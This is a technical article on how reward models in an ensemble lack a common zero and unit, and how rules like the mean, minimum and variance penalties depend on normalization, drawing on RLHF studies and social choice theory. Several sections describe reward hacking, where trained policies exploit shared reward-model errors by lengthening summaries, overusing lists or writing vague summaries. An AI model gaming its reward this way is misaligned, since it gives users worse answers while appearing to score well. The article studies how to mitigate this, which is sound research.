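# Normalizing Reward Model Ensembles: How Rewards Without a Common Scale Are Compared and Combined

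## Why learned rewards have no common scale

A reward model is a trained function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. Developers use these numbers to train language models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to choose among candidate answers. Some train several reward models, called an ensemble, and merge their scores into one. An average of two scores is informative only if a point from one model represents the same amount of reward as a point from the other, which training does not guarantee. A learned reward has no natural zero (the point from which its scores count) and often no natural unit (the size of one point). Normalizing a set of reward functions means choosing a zero, a unit or both for each of them before combining them. Moral philosophers have worked on a problem of the same form, for a person who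 is unsure which moral theory is true.

### What comparisons pin down

Most reward models learn from pairs. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark the one they prefer. To turn these choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1950s statistics in which the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

p(y2 preferred to y1) = sigmoid(r(x,y2) − r(x,y1))

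Here sigmoid(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a gap of 0 gives a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the predicted probability and the training loss don't change either. The added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. For any function C of the prompt, r(x,y) + C(x) fits exactly as well as r(x,y), because C(x) cancels in the subtraction. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a particular problem for ensembles, since two models trained on the same comparisons may end up with different values of C(x). The loss also gives no basis for treating a response that scores 3 on one prompt as better than a response that scores 1 on another.

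The unit of a learned reward measures how reliably annotators choose one response over another, not how much better that response is. One point of reward multiplies the odds of a preference by e, about 2.7. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that when some score reproduces the odds exactly, it is unique up to an additive constant, so doubling every score would spoil the fit. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write the formula with an explicit noise scale, dividing the true gap between two responses by a number that is larger for noisier labels. If the true gaps and the noise both double, the data look the same. A model trained on the choices of hurried annotators will therefore show smaller gaps than one trained on the choices of careful annotators, even if both groups care about the same things to the same degree.

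When the labels contain no disagreement, a reward model can order every training pair correctly. Doubling all its scores then lowers the loss, however large they already are, so the scale of the scores depends on when training stopped.

### What one reward model needs, and what two need

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which draws n responses to a prompt from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the responses matters, so with a single reward model the zero and unit of the reward scale have no effect.

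RLHF proper changes the language model itself, which in this setting is called a policy (a probability distribution over responses to each prompt). Training maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty, beta times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy, the model as it was before reward training. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model is accurate. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as the starting point for their training method:

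policy(y given x) = reference(y given x) × exp(r(x,y)/beta) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding C(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(C(x)/beta), so the factor cancels. Rafailov and colleagues state in two lemmas that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

The unit of reward affects the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, the reward gap between them is 1, and beta is 1. The optimal policy then gives the higher-reward response a probability of 73%. Doubling every reward raises this to 88%, and halving beta instead has the same effect. For a single reward model this is harmless in practice, because tuning beta by experiment automatically corrects for the unit.

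With two reward models, a single beta cannot correct for both units. Suppose model A scores the first response 1 point above the second, while model B scores the second 0.6 above the first. The first response's average score is then higher by 0.2. If B's scores are expressed in a unit half as large, its gap becomes 1.2 and the second response's average is higher by 0.1, although neither model's ranking has changed. Differences in the models' zeros can also affect the result, depending on how the scores are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum of an ensemble meaningless when its members have different values of C(x).

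A single reward model also needs a common zero across prompts if someone uses it to compare responses to different prompts, for example to keep the best 30 percent of a dataset. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested one way to set this zero, using six reward models and 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. They adjusted each score by subtracting the model's mean score on separately generated responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged, but it changed between 23 and 50 percent of the 454 selected responses. The average helpfulness of the selection fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In these models, the offsets that the loss leaves free therefore carried some information about which prompts had good answers.

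### Why people use ensembles

Researchers usually train more than one reward model because of overoptimization. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard against it keeps scoring higher on that reward even after it has started to get worse by the true standard. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for this decline as measured by a stronger evaluator, and treats it as one tractable case of reward hacking, the broader problem of policies exploiting errors in their rewards.

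In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on comparisons labeled by the gold model, then optimized against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed. Under best-of-n, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants, so it rose until d = a/(2b) and then fell. To plot different reward models on one graph, they first had to shift each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the proxies' scores against graded labels, because the gold model's all-or-nothing labels had left the proxies miscalibrated.

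More data increases the attainable gain, but slowly. In the model that Aouad and colleagues propose, the gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range of their experiments, raises the square root of log M by only about 40 percent. Their upper bound applies to any method of using the comparisons, so within that model an ensemble cannot exceed it, though it may use more of the information in the data.

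An ensemble relies on its models making different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. When they flipped a quarter of the labels, best-of-n selection with the ensemble ended up to about 75 percent better on the gold score than with the average single model. In that setting, averaging the models' scores led to overoptimization, but taking the lowest score or lowering a response's score when the models disagreed did not. In reinforcement learning, those last two rules still needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, compared with 0.2 for a single model.

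Eisenstein and colleagues built 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. Accuracy on held-out data barely varied, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant dialogue. Ensembles did better than individual models, but all members shared some errors, such as giving a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question, and no way of combining the scores removes such errors.

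### Rewards inferred from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behavior instead of comparisons. Given a record of what an expert did in various states of an environment, it looks for a reward function under which those actions make sense. There are always many such functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a small example in which the expert keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behavior.

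They kept all the candidate reward functions and weighted them by probability. The method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before seeing any data. It then assumes that the expert chooses an action more often the higher its long-run value, with a parameter for how reliably the expert picks good actions. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. A posterior sample is one reward function drawn from this distribution. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a distribution is useful because it allows policies that are robust to the remaining uncertainty and shows where more demonstrations would help most.

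Rewards inferred from an expert's choices have a similar scale problem. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state raises the long-run value of every action equally, so the expert's choices remain as likely as before. Doubling the rewards while halving the reliability parameter also leaves these likelihoods unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data. Part of it comes from potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds the discounted Φ(s') minus Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. The optimal policies stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) reports that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left when the expert chooses with a known degree of randomness.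 It leaves one free number per state, much as pairwise comparisons leave one per prompt. If the expert always takes the best action, any positive multiple of the reward explains the recorded choices equally well, so the prior has to set the unit.

### The same problem between moral theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is true may give some credence, meaning a probability of being true, to each of several theories and still have to act. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* describes the most widely suggested rule for this situation, which is to maximize expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one theory. For each option, the person multiplies its choice-worthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds up the results, then takes the option with the largest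 sum. This is the expected utility calculation with theories in place of states of the world, but unlike the ordinary version, it requires a fact about how large a difference in choice-worthiness on one theory is compared with a difference on another.

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism ranks them by the sum. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population is wrong on the average view, but failing to do so is wrong on the total view. Suppose the choice is between one billion people at wellbeing 10 each and four billion at 5. Choosing the larger population lowers the average by 5 and raises the total by 10 billion. A person with half their credence in each theory might compare the two wrongs by adding these changes, weighted by credence. They get about 5 billion, so they go ahead. If they instead record the total in units of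 ten billion, which no total utilitarian could object to, the sum becomes 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, and they should not go ahead.

Utility, as economists define it, has no fixed scale or zero point. If someone's preferences over gambles satisfy the consistency axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function u represents them, but so does any positive affine transformation a × u + b, where a is positive and b is any number. When several theories' utilities are weighted by credence and added together, b does not change the decision, because it adds equally to the expected value of every option. But a can change it, because multiplying one theory's utilities by ten has the same effect as believing in that theory ten times as strongly relative to the others. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), who trained agents on several moral theories at once, describe this problem in *Reinforcement Learning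 Under Moral Uncertainty* with an example in which one theory is measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils".

Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories are never possible or, like John Broome, that they almost never are. Several consider this an objection to the rule. Others look for a principled unit, for instance by giving every theory the same range or variance.

### Estimates of one quantity, and different values

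The five reward models of Coste and colleagues all estimate the same quantity, so where they disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Similarly, each posterior sample in IRL is a guess at the single reward function the expert is assumed to have. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, therefore treat both ensemble members and posterior samples as draws from one probability distribution over the reward of a response.

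In other ensembles, the members measure different values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy as one remedy for a reward model that reduces every quality to one number. A safe but unhelpful response may correctly get a high safety score and a low helpfulness score, and more data would not make the two agree. The moral theories in Ecoffet and Lehman's agents also belong in this group, at least in how they enter the decision, because each ranks actions by its own standard, even though only one of them may be true.

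The case for normalizing may depend on whether the models estimate the same quantity or different ones, such as helpfulness and safety. When they estimate the same quantity, a difference in scale could be an accident of training, or it could reflect how much each model has learned. When they estimate helpfulness and safety, somebody has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and the unit derived from annotators' choices does not obviously settle that. If annotators agree 95 percent of the time on which of two responses is more helpful, and 73 percent of the time on which is safer, the reward gaps are about 3 points and 1 point, regardless of how much the difference in safety matters. An ensemble can also combine both cases. Five helpfulness models and five safety models, each trained from its own seed, differ both because they were trained separately and because they estimate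 different quantities, and a single rescaling applied to all ten does not separate the two causes.

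## What each rule for combining rewards takes for granted

Suppose k reward models each score every candidate response to a prompt, and a developer wants to combine the k scores into one number per response. Common rules for doing this make different assumptions about the scales of the scores. One can test a rule's assumptions by changing the scales and checking whether the same response still comes first. For models trained on comparisons, the obvious change is to add a constant to all of one model's scores on a prompt, which does not change the training loss. Multiplying one model's scores by a positive number is harder to justify, because the loss usually fixes their unit. But that unit reflects how consistent the annotators were, so it is still useful to know which rules depend on it.

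### Sums and averages

mean = (r1 + ... + rk) / k

weighted sum = w1 × r1 + ... + wk × rk

Summing rewards works with any choice of zero point for each model, even one that varies by prompt. Adding a separate constant to each model's scores on a prompt shifts every response's total by the same amount, so the highest-scoring response and its lead stay the same. The optimal policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because the shift depends only on the prompt.

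Ranking responses by their average reward depends on the units each model uses. Suppose three models score response A at 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1, and response B at 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5. A has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.2. Doubling the third model's scores, which is the same as halving its unit, would put B ahead, at about 1.37 against 1.33. Changing all three units by the same factor would leave A ahead.

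In a weighted sum of rewards, doubling a model's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight. A developer who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 therefore hasn't settled which matters more, because that also depends on the scale of each model's scores.

### Median and minimum

The median takes the middle score, so one extreme score cannot move the result far. The minimum takes the lowest score, which Coste and colleagues call worst-case optimization. They argue that a policy gains nothing by exploiting errors in some of the models as long as at least one model does not overestimate the response.

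Both rules compare one model's 0.1 with another model's 1.8, and that comparison is meaningless if each model has its own zero. The table below shows the three-model example before and after adding 2 to both of the third model's scores, a change that no set of comparisons could reveal. It also includes two rules that subtract a penalty for disagreement. SD is the standard deviation of the three scores.

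| Rule | A, B before | Winner | A, B after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.30, 1.20 | A | 1.97, 1.87 | A |
| Median | 1.80, 1.00 | A | 2.00, 2.10 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10, 0.50 | B | 1.80, 1.00 | A |
| Mean − SD | 0.45, 0.53 | B | 1.84, 1.23 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.94, 0.98 | B | 1.96, 1.67 | A |

Only the mean still ranks the same response first. In a more extreme case, one model's zero puts all its scores on a prompt far below the others'. The minimum is then always that model's score, so the other models have no effect. The median of three models' scores never comes from a model that scores far above or below the other two.

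The median and minimum require less than the mean in another respect. Applying the same increasing transformation to every model's rewards, even a nonlinear one, leaves their winner unchanged. For the median, this holds only with an odd number of models, because with an even number the usual definition averages the middle two. A nonlinear transformation can change the mean's winner, because the mean depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

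### Penalties for disagreement

Coste and colleagues also used uncertainty-weighted optimization, which subtracts a multiple of the variance across the ensemble:

reward = mean − λ × variance

Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead. Both penalties require the reward models to share a zero point, as the table shows. If each model has its own offset, the variance of every response's scores changes by a fixed amount, which would be harmless alone, plus twice the covariance between the offsets and the scores, which differs from one response to the next.

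The two penalties respond differently to a change of scale. The standard deviation is in points of reward, so halving every model's scores halves both the mean and the penalty and doesn't change the winner. Variance is in squared points, so halving all the scores in the example's "before" column divides the variance by four. The totals become 0.56 for A and 0.54 for B, and A now wins. With the variance penalty, the coefficient λ is therefore in units of one over reward, and a value tuned on one ensemble has no particular meaning on another.

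Both penalties can also reject a response that every model scores higher than the alternative. If three models all score A at 0, and score B at 0.1, 0.1 and 5, then B's mean is 1.73 and its standard deviation is 2.31. Subtracting the standard deviation leaves B at −0.58, below A's 0. Taking the minimum also protects against a single runaway score, which is what an exploited reward model would produce, but it still ranks B above A, at 0.1 to 0.

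A variance penalty assumes that disagreement between reward models is a sign of error. When the models score different qualities, such as safety and helpfulness, a safe refusal can score high on one and low on the other. The penalty then lowers its reward even though neither score is uncertain or wrong.

### Sen's comparability classes

Welfare economists faced the same question about people. To rank social options by everyone's wellbeing, they had to decide which comparisons of wellbeing between people made sense. Amartya Sen proposed describing such decisions through invariance conditions, which require the ranking to be the same for any two sets of numbers that carry the same information. In *On Weights and Measures*, Sen (1977) wrote that such conditions make some types of information "inadmissible".

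The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists the resulting classes. The table below uses them to sort the combination rules, treating reward models as persons and responses as social options. The last row is a stricter class than the standard ones, and only the variance penalty requires it.

| Changes that carry no information | Class | Rules that keep their winner |
|---|---|---|
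| A separate zero and unit for each model | No comparability | Ranking by one chosen model |
| A separate zero for each model, one common change of unit | Unit comparability | Mean, weighted sum |
| One increasing transformation for all models | Level comparability | Minimum, median of an odd number |
| One change of zero and unit for all models | Full comparability | All of the above, and mean − SD |
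| One change of zero for all models, unit fixed | Full comparability with a fixed unit | All of the above, and mean − λ × variance |

An ensemble trained on a single set of comparisons fits the second row if one accepts the Bradley-Terry unit. A one-point difference in reward then means the same log-odds of a preference in every model, though each model's zero is still arbitrary on every prompt. This is enough to justify summing the rewards, but the median, the minimum and the penalties also require information about the zeros.

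The first row applies to anyone who also doubts that the rewards share a unit. Kenneth Arrow had proved that there is no satisfactory way to combine several people's preferences from rankings alone. In 1970, Sen extended this result to utilities with meaningful differences, provided that they can't be compared between people (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*). With at least three options, no rule can do all of the following: handle every possible set of utilities, produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options by the utilities of those two alone, and avoid giving one person the whole decision.

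For reward models, the natural condition to give up is that the ranking of two options depends only on their own scores, and normalization usually violates it. If a developer divides each model's scores by their standard deviation over the candidate responses, a new candidate can change the divisors and reverse the order of two responses whose raw scores stayed the same. Alternatively, developers can use outside information to make the scores comparable, for instance by agreeing on what a point means.

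Blackorby and Bossert's survey also covers the drawbacks of rules like the median and minimum, which they call positional dictatorships because the member in a certain position, such as the worst off, determines the ranking. These rules can miss an improvement for one member that leaves the others no worse off. They also let indifferent members affect the outcome. If a safety model scores two harmless responses at −4 and every other model scores both higher, the responses tie under the minimum, even if the other models score one far above the other.

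### From the mean to the minimum in one formula

Hahami and colleagues derive the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single expression:

reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r_i/β))

The derivation assumes an adversary who reweights the members' scores to minimize the expected reward, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The adversary's best choice is to give each score r_i a weight proportional to exp(−r_i/β), so low scores count for more. When β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. Reward-robust RLHF is based on the idea of training against such an adversary, and optimizes for the worst plausible reward instead of the expected one.

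Expanding the formula gives the mean, minus the variance divided by 2β, plus terms for skewness and heavier tails. If the scores follow a normal distribution, those later terms vanish, leaving the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This also resolves the problem with the penalty's unit, because β is in points of reward, and halving both β and every score leaves the winner unchanged.

Economists have known this formula since around 1970. Blackorby and Bossert describe the Kolm-Pollak orderings, which rank options by the negative sum of exp(−γ × utility). With γ = 1/β, these give the same ranking as the formula of Hahami and colleagues. The ranking matches that of the plain sum at γ = 0 and approaches that of the minimum as γ grows. The full formula also respects unanimity, meaning it never rejects a response that every model scores higher, so that fault comes from cutting off the expansion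 after the variance.

Dropping the terms after the variance can badly distort the result. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 3 and the other two at −1, with β at 0.2. The mean is 2.2 and the variance 2.56, so the penalized reward is 2.2 − 6.4 = −4.2, far below the lowest score. The full formula gives −0.68. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's own scores could produce a value below their minimum. They still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 percent.

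Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, which would leave nothing to tune. Coste and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.01 would then give a λ of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that worked best for them in best-of-n selection. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned λ makes up for poorly calibrated variances. They concede that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

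### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues' study was the first to use reward model ensembles against overoptimization in language models. It used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Best-of-n selection chose from up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

The choice of rule made little difference to best-of-n. The study's headline gains, which compare ensembles with single models, were about 30 percent for all three rules without label noise. With label noise and reward models of 44 million parameters, an ensemble's pick had a higher gold score than a single model's pick 57.8 percent of the time for the mean, 58.3 percent for the minimum and 58.2 percent for the variance penalty.

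The rules produced different results under proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. With the smallest reward models, the mean won only 50.8 percent of comparisons against single models, while the minimum won 57.9 percent and the variance penalty 59.0 percent. With the largest, the mean won 56.2 percent and the variance penalty 63.1 percent. Under label noise, the variance across the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but by only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. This suggests that the mean did worse because it pushed the policy toward responses that some models overrated.

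Coste and colleagues applied all three rules to the models' raw outputs. Their paper describes no step that aligns zeros or units, and neither does the guide to their published code, *llm_optimization*, which lists only the rule and the weight on the variance as settings for combining scores. This may have worked because the five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same comparisons, so their arbitrary offsets were probably similar. If the offsets had been far apart, the minimum would mostly have returned the score of whichever model had the lowest offset on each prompt, and it is hard to see how it could then have beaten the single models by so much.

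Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the arbitrary zeros of their reward models by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. They used Google's older T5 models, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, and combined five reward models at a time. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source. For the last task, the reward models learned from labels on individual examples instead of comparisons, so their zeros were not arbitrary and needed no correction.

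How the reward models were trained mattered more than how their scores were combined. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models, best-of-n selection beat the starting policy on 90 percent of prompts when averaging the scores of five models from different pretraining runs. The figure was 87.3 percent when the five models differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3 percent with a single model. Differences between the combining rules were small, and the mean usually performed best or close to it.

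Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse than the other rules overall, unlike Coste and colleagues. Misaligned zeros are unlikely to explain the difference, since only Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for them. Noise is a more likely explanation. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of their labels and used mostly small reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues also saw the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty slightly outperform the mean with their smaller models on Reddit summaries. These cautious rules seem to help when individual models are unreliable, but when the models are fairly good, the minimum discards four out of five scores for little benefit.

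### Errors that no normalization removes

The reward hacking that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles was behavior that all five members rewarded, so there was no disagreement to penalize and no low score for the minimum to select. Differences in scale played no part. About 8 percent of the assistant replies in the human data were in list format, among both preferred and rejected replies, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble the share was roughly half. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. Training for factual consistency instead made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers in them, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

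*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that such errors can't be detected from the scores alone. Let h be any function of the response that averages to zero over the candidates. If true quality were higher by h and every model's error were lower by h, every score would be unchanged. Normalization and the rules for combining scores use only the scores, so they give the same result in both cases. Detecting the shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

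The paper also calculates how little averaging helps when models share errors. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a variance of 1, then the average of five models has an error variance of 1.2. Using ten models lowers it to 1.1, and adding more can never bring it below 1. The expected disagreement among the five models is 0.8, and it would stay at 0.8 without the shared part, even though the error variance of their average would fall to 0.2. In one of the paper's tests, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

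Judges can also appear to disagree more than they do. The paper puts each judge's scores on a common scale by subtracting one number and dividing by another, both estimated on separate data. This aligns the judges on average over all prompts, but a judge's scores may still run high on one prompt and low on the next. Two judges can therefore appear to disagree about every response to a prompt even when they assign the same score gaps between those responses.

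The paper compared six rules for combining scores from judges aligned in this way. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, which it seldom got right, and five judges chose among them. At least one answer was correct for about 37 percent of the problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0 percent of all 120 problems, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty each for 10.8 percent, and the best single judge for 7.5 percent. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. With so few correct answers, the test could detect only large differences, but its result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of rule matters less than having several judges.

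### Cheaper ensembles and newer rules

Training and running five full reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work has tried to reduce it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final linear layer for each member. It combines the members with the minimum, on the grounds that this is simpler than a mean or a confidence bound and handles uncertainty from limited data better. Other researchers have used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights for each member and leaves the large network fixed. Eisenstein and colleagues note that such ensembles vary only in fine-tuning. Their members start from the same pretrained network, so they probably share more errors than models from separate pretraining runs.

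Averaging the weights of several models, instead of their scores, produces one reward model that takes no more compute to run than any other. This leaves no scores to combine, but it also loses the disagreement between members, as Hahami and colleagues point out. Another option that takes little compute is to keep one network and compute a probability distribution over its last layer, which gives a mean and a variance for every response. The variance is in the same unit as the mean, but the zero is not fixed, so part of the variance may reflect the free constant for each prompt rather than doubt about which response is better.

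More recent papers build the uncertainty into the training of the policy or the choice of response. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) builds it into training, using uncertainty estimates from either an ensemble or a prompted language model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of several rewards, but first gives them a common zero. Direct preference optimization trains a policy without a separate reward model, and the policy then implies a reward, β × log(policy/reference), up to an unknown constant for each prompt. The method trains several such policies on different parts of the data. From each implied reward it subtracts an average over responses to the same prompt that the policy did not train on, then takes the lowest value. This relies on the convention that the true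 reward averages zero over the data for each prompt, which adds no restriction because the constant is arbitrary.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models disagreement between people by treating a response's reward as a quantity that varies across users. It chooses among a fixed set of candidate responses without retraining. Its main rule is the same exponential formula that Hahami and colleagues use. The gap between the mean reward and the formula's value, which the paper calls the risk premium, measures how controversial a response is. A developer can cap this gap or penalize it further.

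There is also a statistical argument for subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. When raters disagree strongly about a response, a handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of its average score, so a careful chooser should require a higher observed mean. The required margin shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so it is half as large with 20 raters as with 5. On the prompts where people disagreed most, the responses chosen by DARC received higher and less varied human scores than the baseline's.

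Differences in scale cause little trouble in the basic version of the method. The theory assumes that all raters use the same bounded rating scale. In practice, several human ratings per response are seldom available, so the method perturbs the input to a reward model and measures how much the scores vary. These scores share a zero and a unit because they come from a single model.

Zou and colleagues see an advantage in the risk premium staying the same when a constant is added to the reward, because learned rewards often have no fixed zero or unit. But the premium is unchanged only if every score shifts by the same constant, and separate scorers can shift by different ones. If two scorers both give a response 1 point, the premium is zero. Adding 2 to all of one scorer's scores, which its training would allow, raises the premium to 0.43 when β is 1, although the scorers still agree on the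 difference between any two responses. DARC's extension to several scorers therefore standardizes each scorer's values within the prompt before it penalizes their disagreement.

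## Fixing the zero: centering and reference points

Most rules for combining rewards, other than sums and averages, need a shared zero. Comparisons between responses don't determine one, so the developer has to choose it. Statisticians who estimate chess players' strengths from match results face the same choice, and the usual convention, according to *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022), is to make the strengths sum to zero. A tournament has a fixed list of players to sum over, but a reward model can score any response to any prompt, so the developer also has to decide which responses' rewards should average zero, and whether on every prompt or only overall.

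### Centering each pair

The term that Eisenstein and colleagues add to the training loss is a penalty on each pair of scores:

penalty = η × (r(x,y+) + r(x,y−))²

Here y+ is the preferred response, y− is the rejected one, and η is a small positive number. (Eisenstein and colleagues print the term with a plus sign in an objective they maximize, which would drive the sums away from zero, but it is clear from the text that they meant to subtract it.) The penalty disappears when the two scores are equally far above and below zero, so it places the zero halfway between them. If a model scores a pair at 7 and 5, the penalty is 144η. Moving the scores to 1 and −1 removes the penalty and keeps the gap of 2.

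When a prompt has several pairs, the penalty also affects the gaps between scores. If three responses score 2, 0 and −2, and annotators compared all three pairs, the pair sums are 2, 0 and −2. No single shift of the scores makes all three sums zero, so the penalty pushes the scores slightly closer together, which is a reason to keep η small.

*Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes two other ways to add a penalty, for tournaments. One adds a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss to every matchup. This shrinks the differences between players but doesn't set the zero, so the statistician still has to center the results. The other sets the zero by adding a "phantom player" of fixed strength, against whom every real player has a balanced record. For a reward model, the phantom would be an imaginary response with a score of zero that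 every real response beats half the time. It would pull each score toward zero separately, so it would shrink the gap between scores of 1 and −1, which the pair penalty does not.

Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the documentation for a widely used training library, describes the pair penalty as an optional way to get outputs that average zero. The penalty is off by default, and the recommended coefficient is 0.01. According to the documentation, people often center outputs by subtracting the model's average score after training. For an ensemble, the two methods are not equivalent, because subtracting one average shifts a model's scores on all prompts by the same amount, while the pair penalty acts on each training prompt separately.

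On a new prompt, a reward model's zero is where training leads it to place the midpoint of a typical pair's scores. Models trained on the same pairs should have similar zeros. But if one model was trained on pairs of weak responses and another on pairs of strong ones, a middling response may score above zero in the first and below zero in the second, even if both models assign the same score difference to any two responses.

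### Human-written answers as the zero

Other developers set the zero after training, using answers that people wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts and shifted their reward model's outputs so that the human-written reference summaries had a mean score of 0. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) did the same with answers written by their labelers. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work and described the procedure. They ran the reward model on every post with its reference summary, averaged the scores, and corrected for that average with a constant in the model's last layer.

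Adding a constant to every reward does not change the optimal policy when the reward model is the only source of reward, but it can when a developer sets some rewards separately. For example, during reinforcement learning, some responses reach the length limit before producing the end-of-text token. The reward model learned to score texts only at that token, so its output for an unfinished response is meaningless. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed reward of −1, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also recommends a penalty.

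How harshly a reward of −1 penalizes an unfinished summary depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. On validation data, the mean score was 4.8 for the largest models and 0.9 for the middle size. Among the middle-sized models, the mean varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4, while scores within a single model had a standard deviation of only 1.4. These figures presumably describe the models before centering, since a mean of 4.8 would otherwise put ordinary summaries far above human-written ones. A reward of −1 is a severe penalty when scores average 4.8, but it would favor unfinished summaries if a seed happened to produce scores averaging −3. After centering, −1 means one point worse than the average human-written summary, whichever seed the developer used.

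The zero can also matter for agents that receive a reward at every step. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) notes that shifting the reward changes the optimal policy when an episode can truly end. An agent that loses 0.1 per step does best to reach the exit quickly. Adding 0.2 to each step's reward turns the loss into a gain of 0.1, so the agent does best to avoid the exit unless exiting itself earns a large enough reward.

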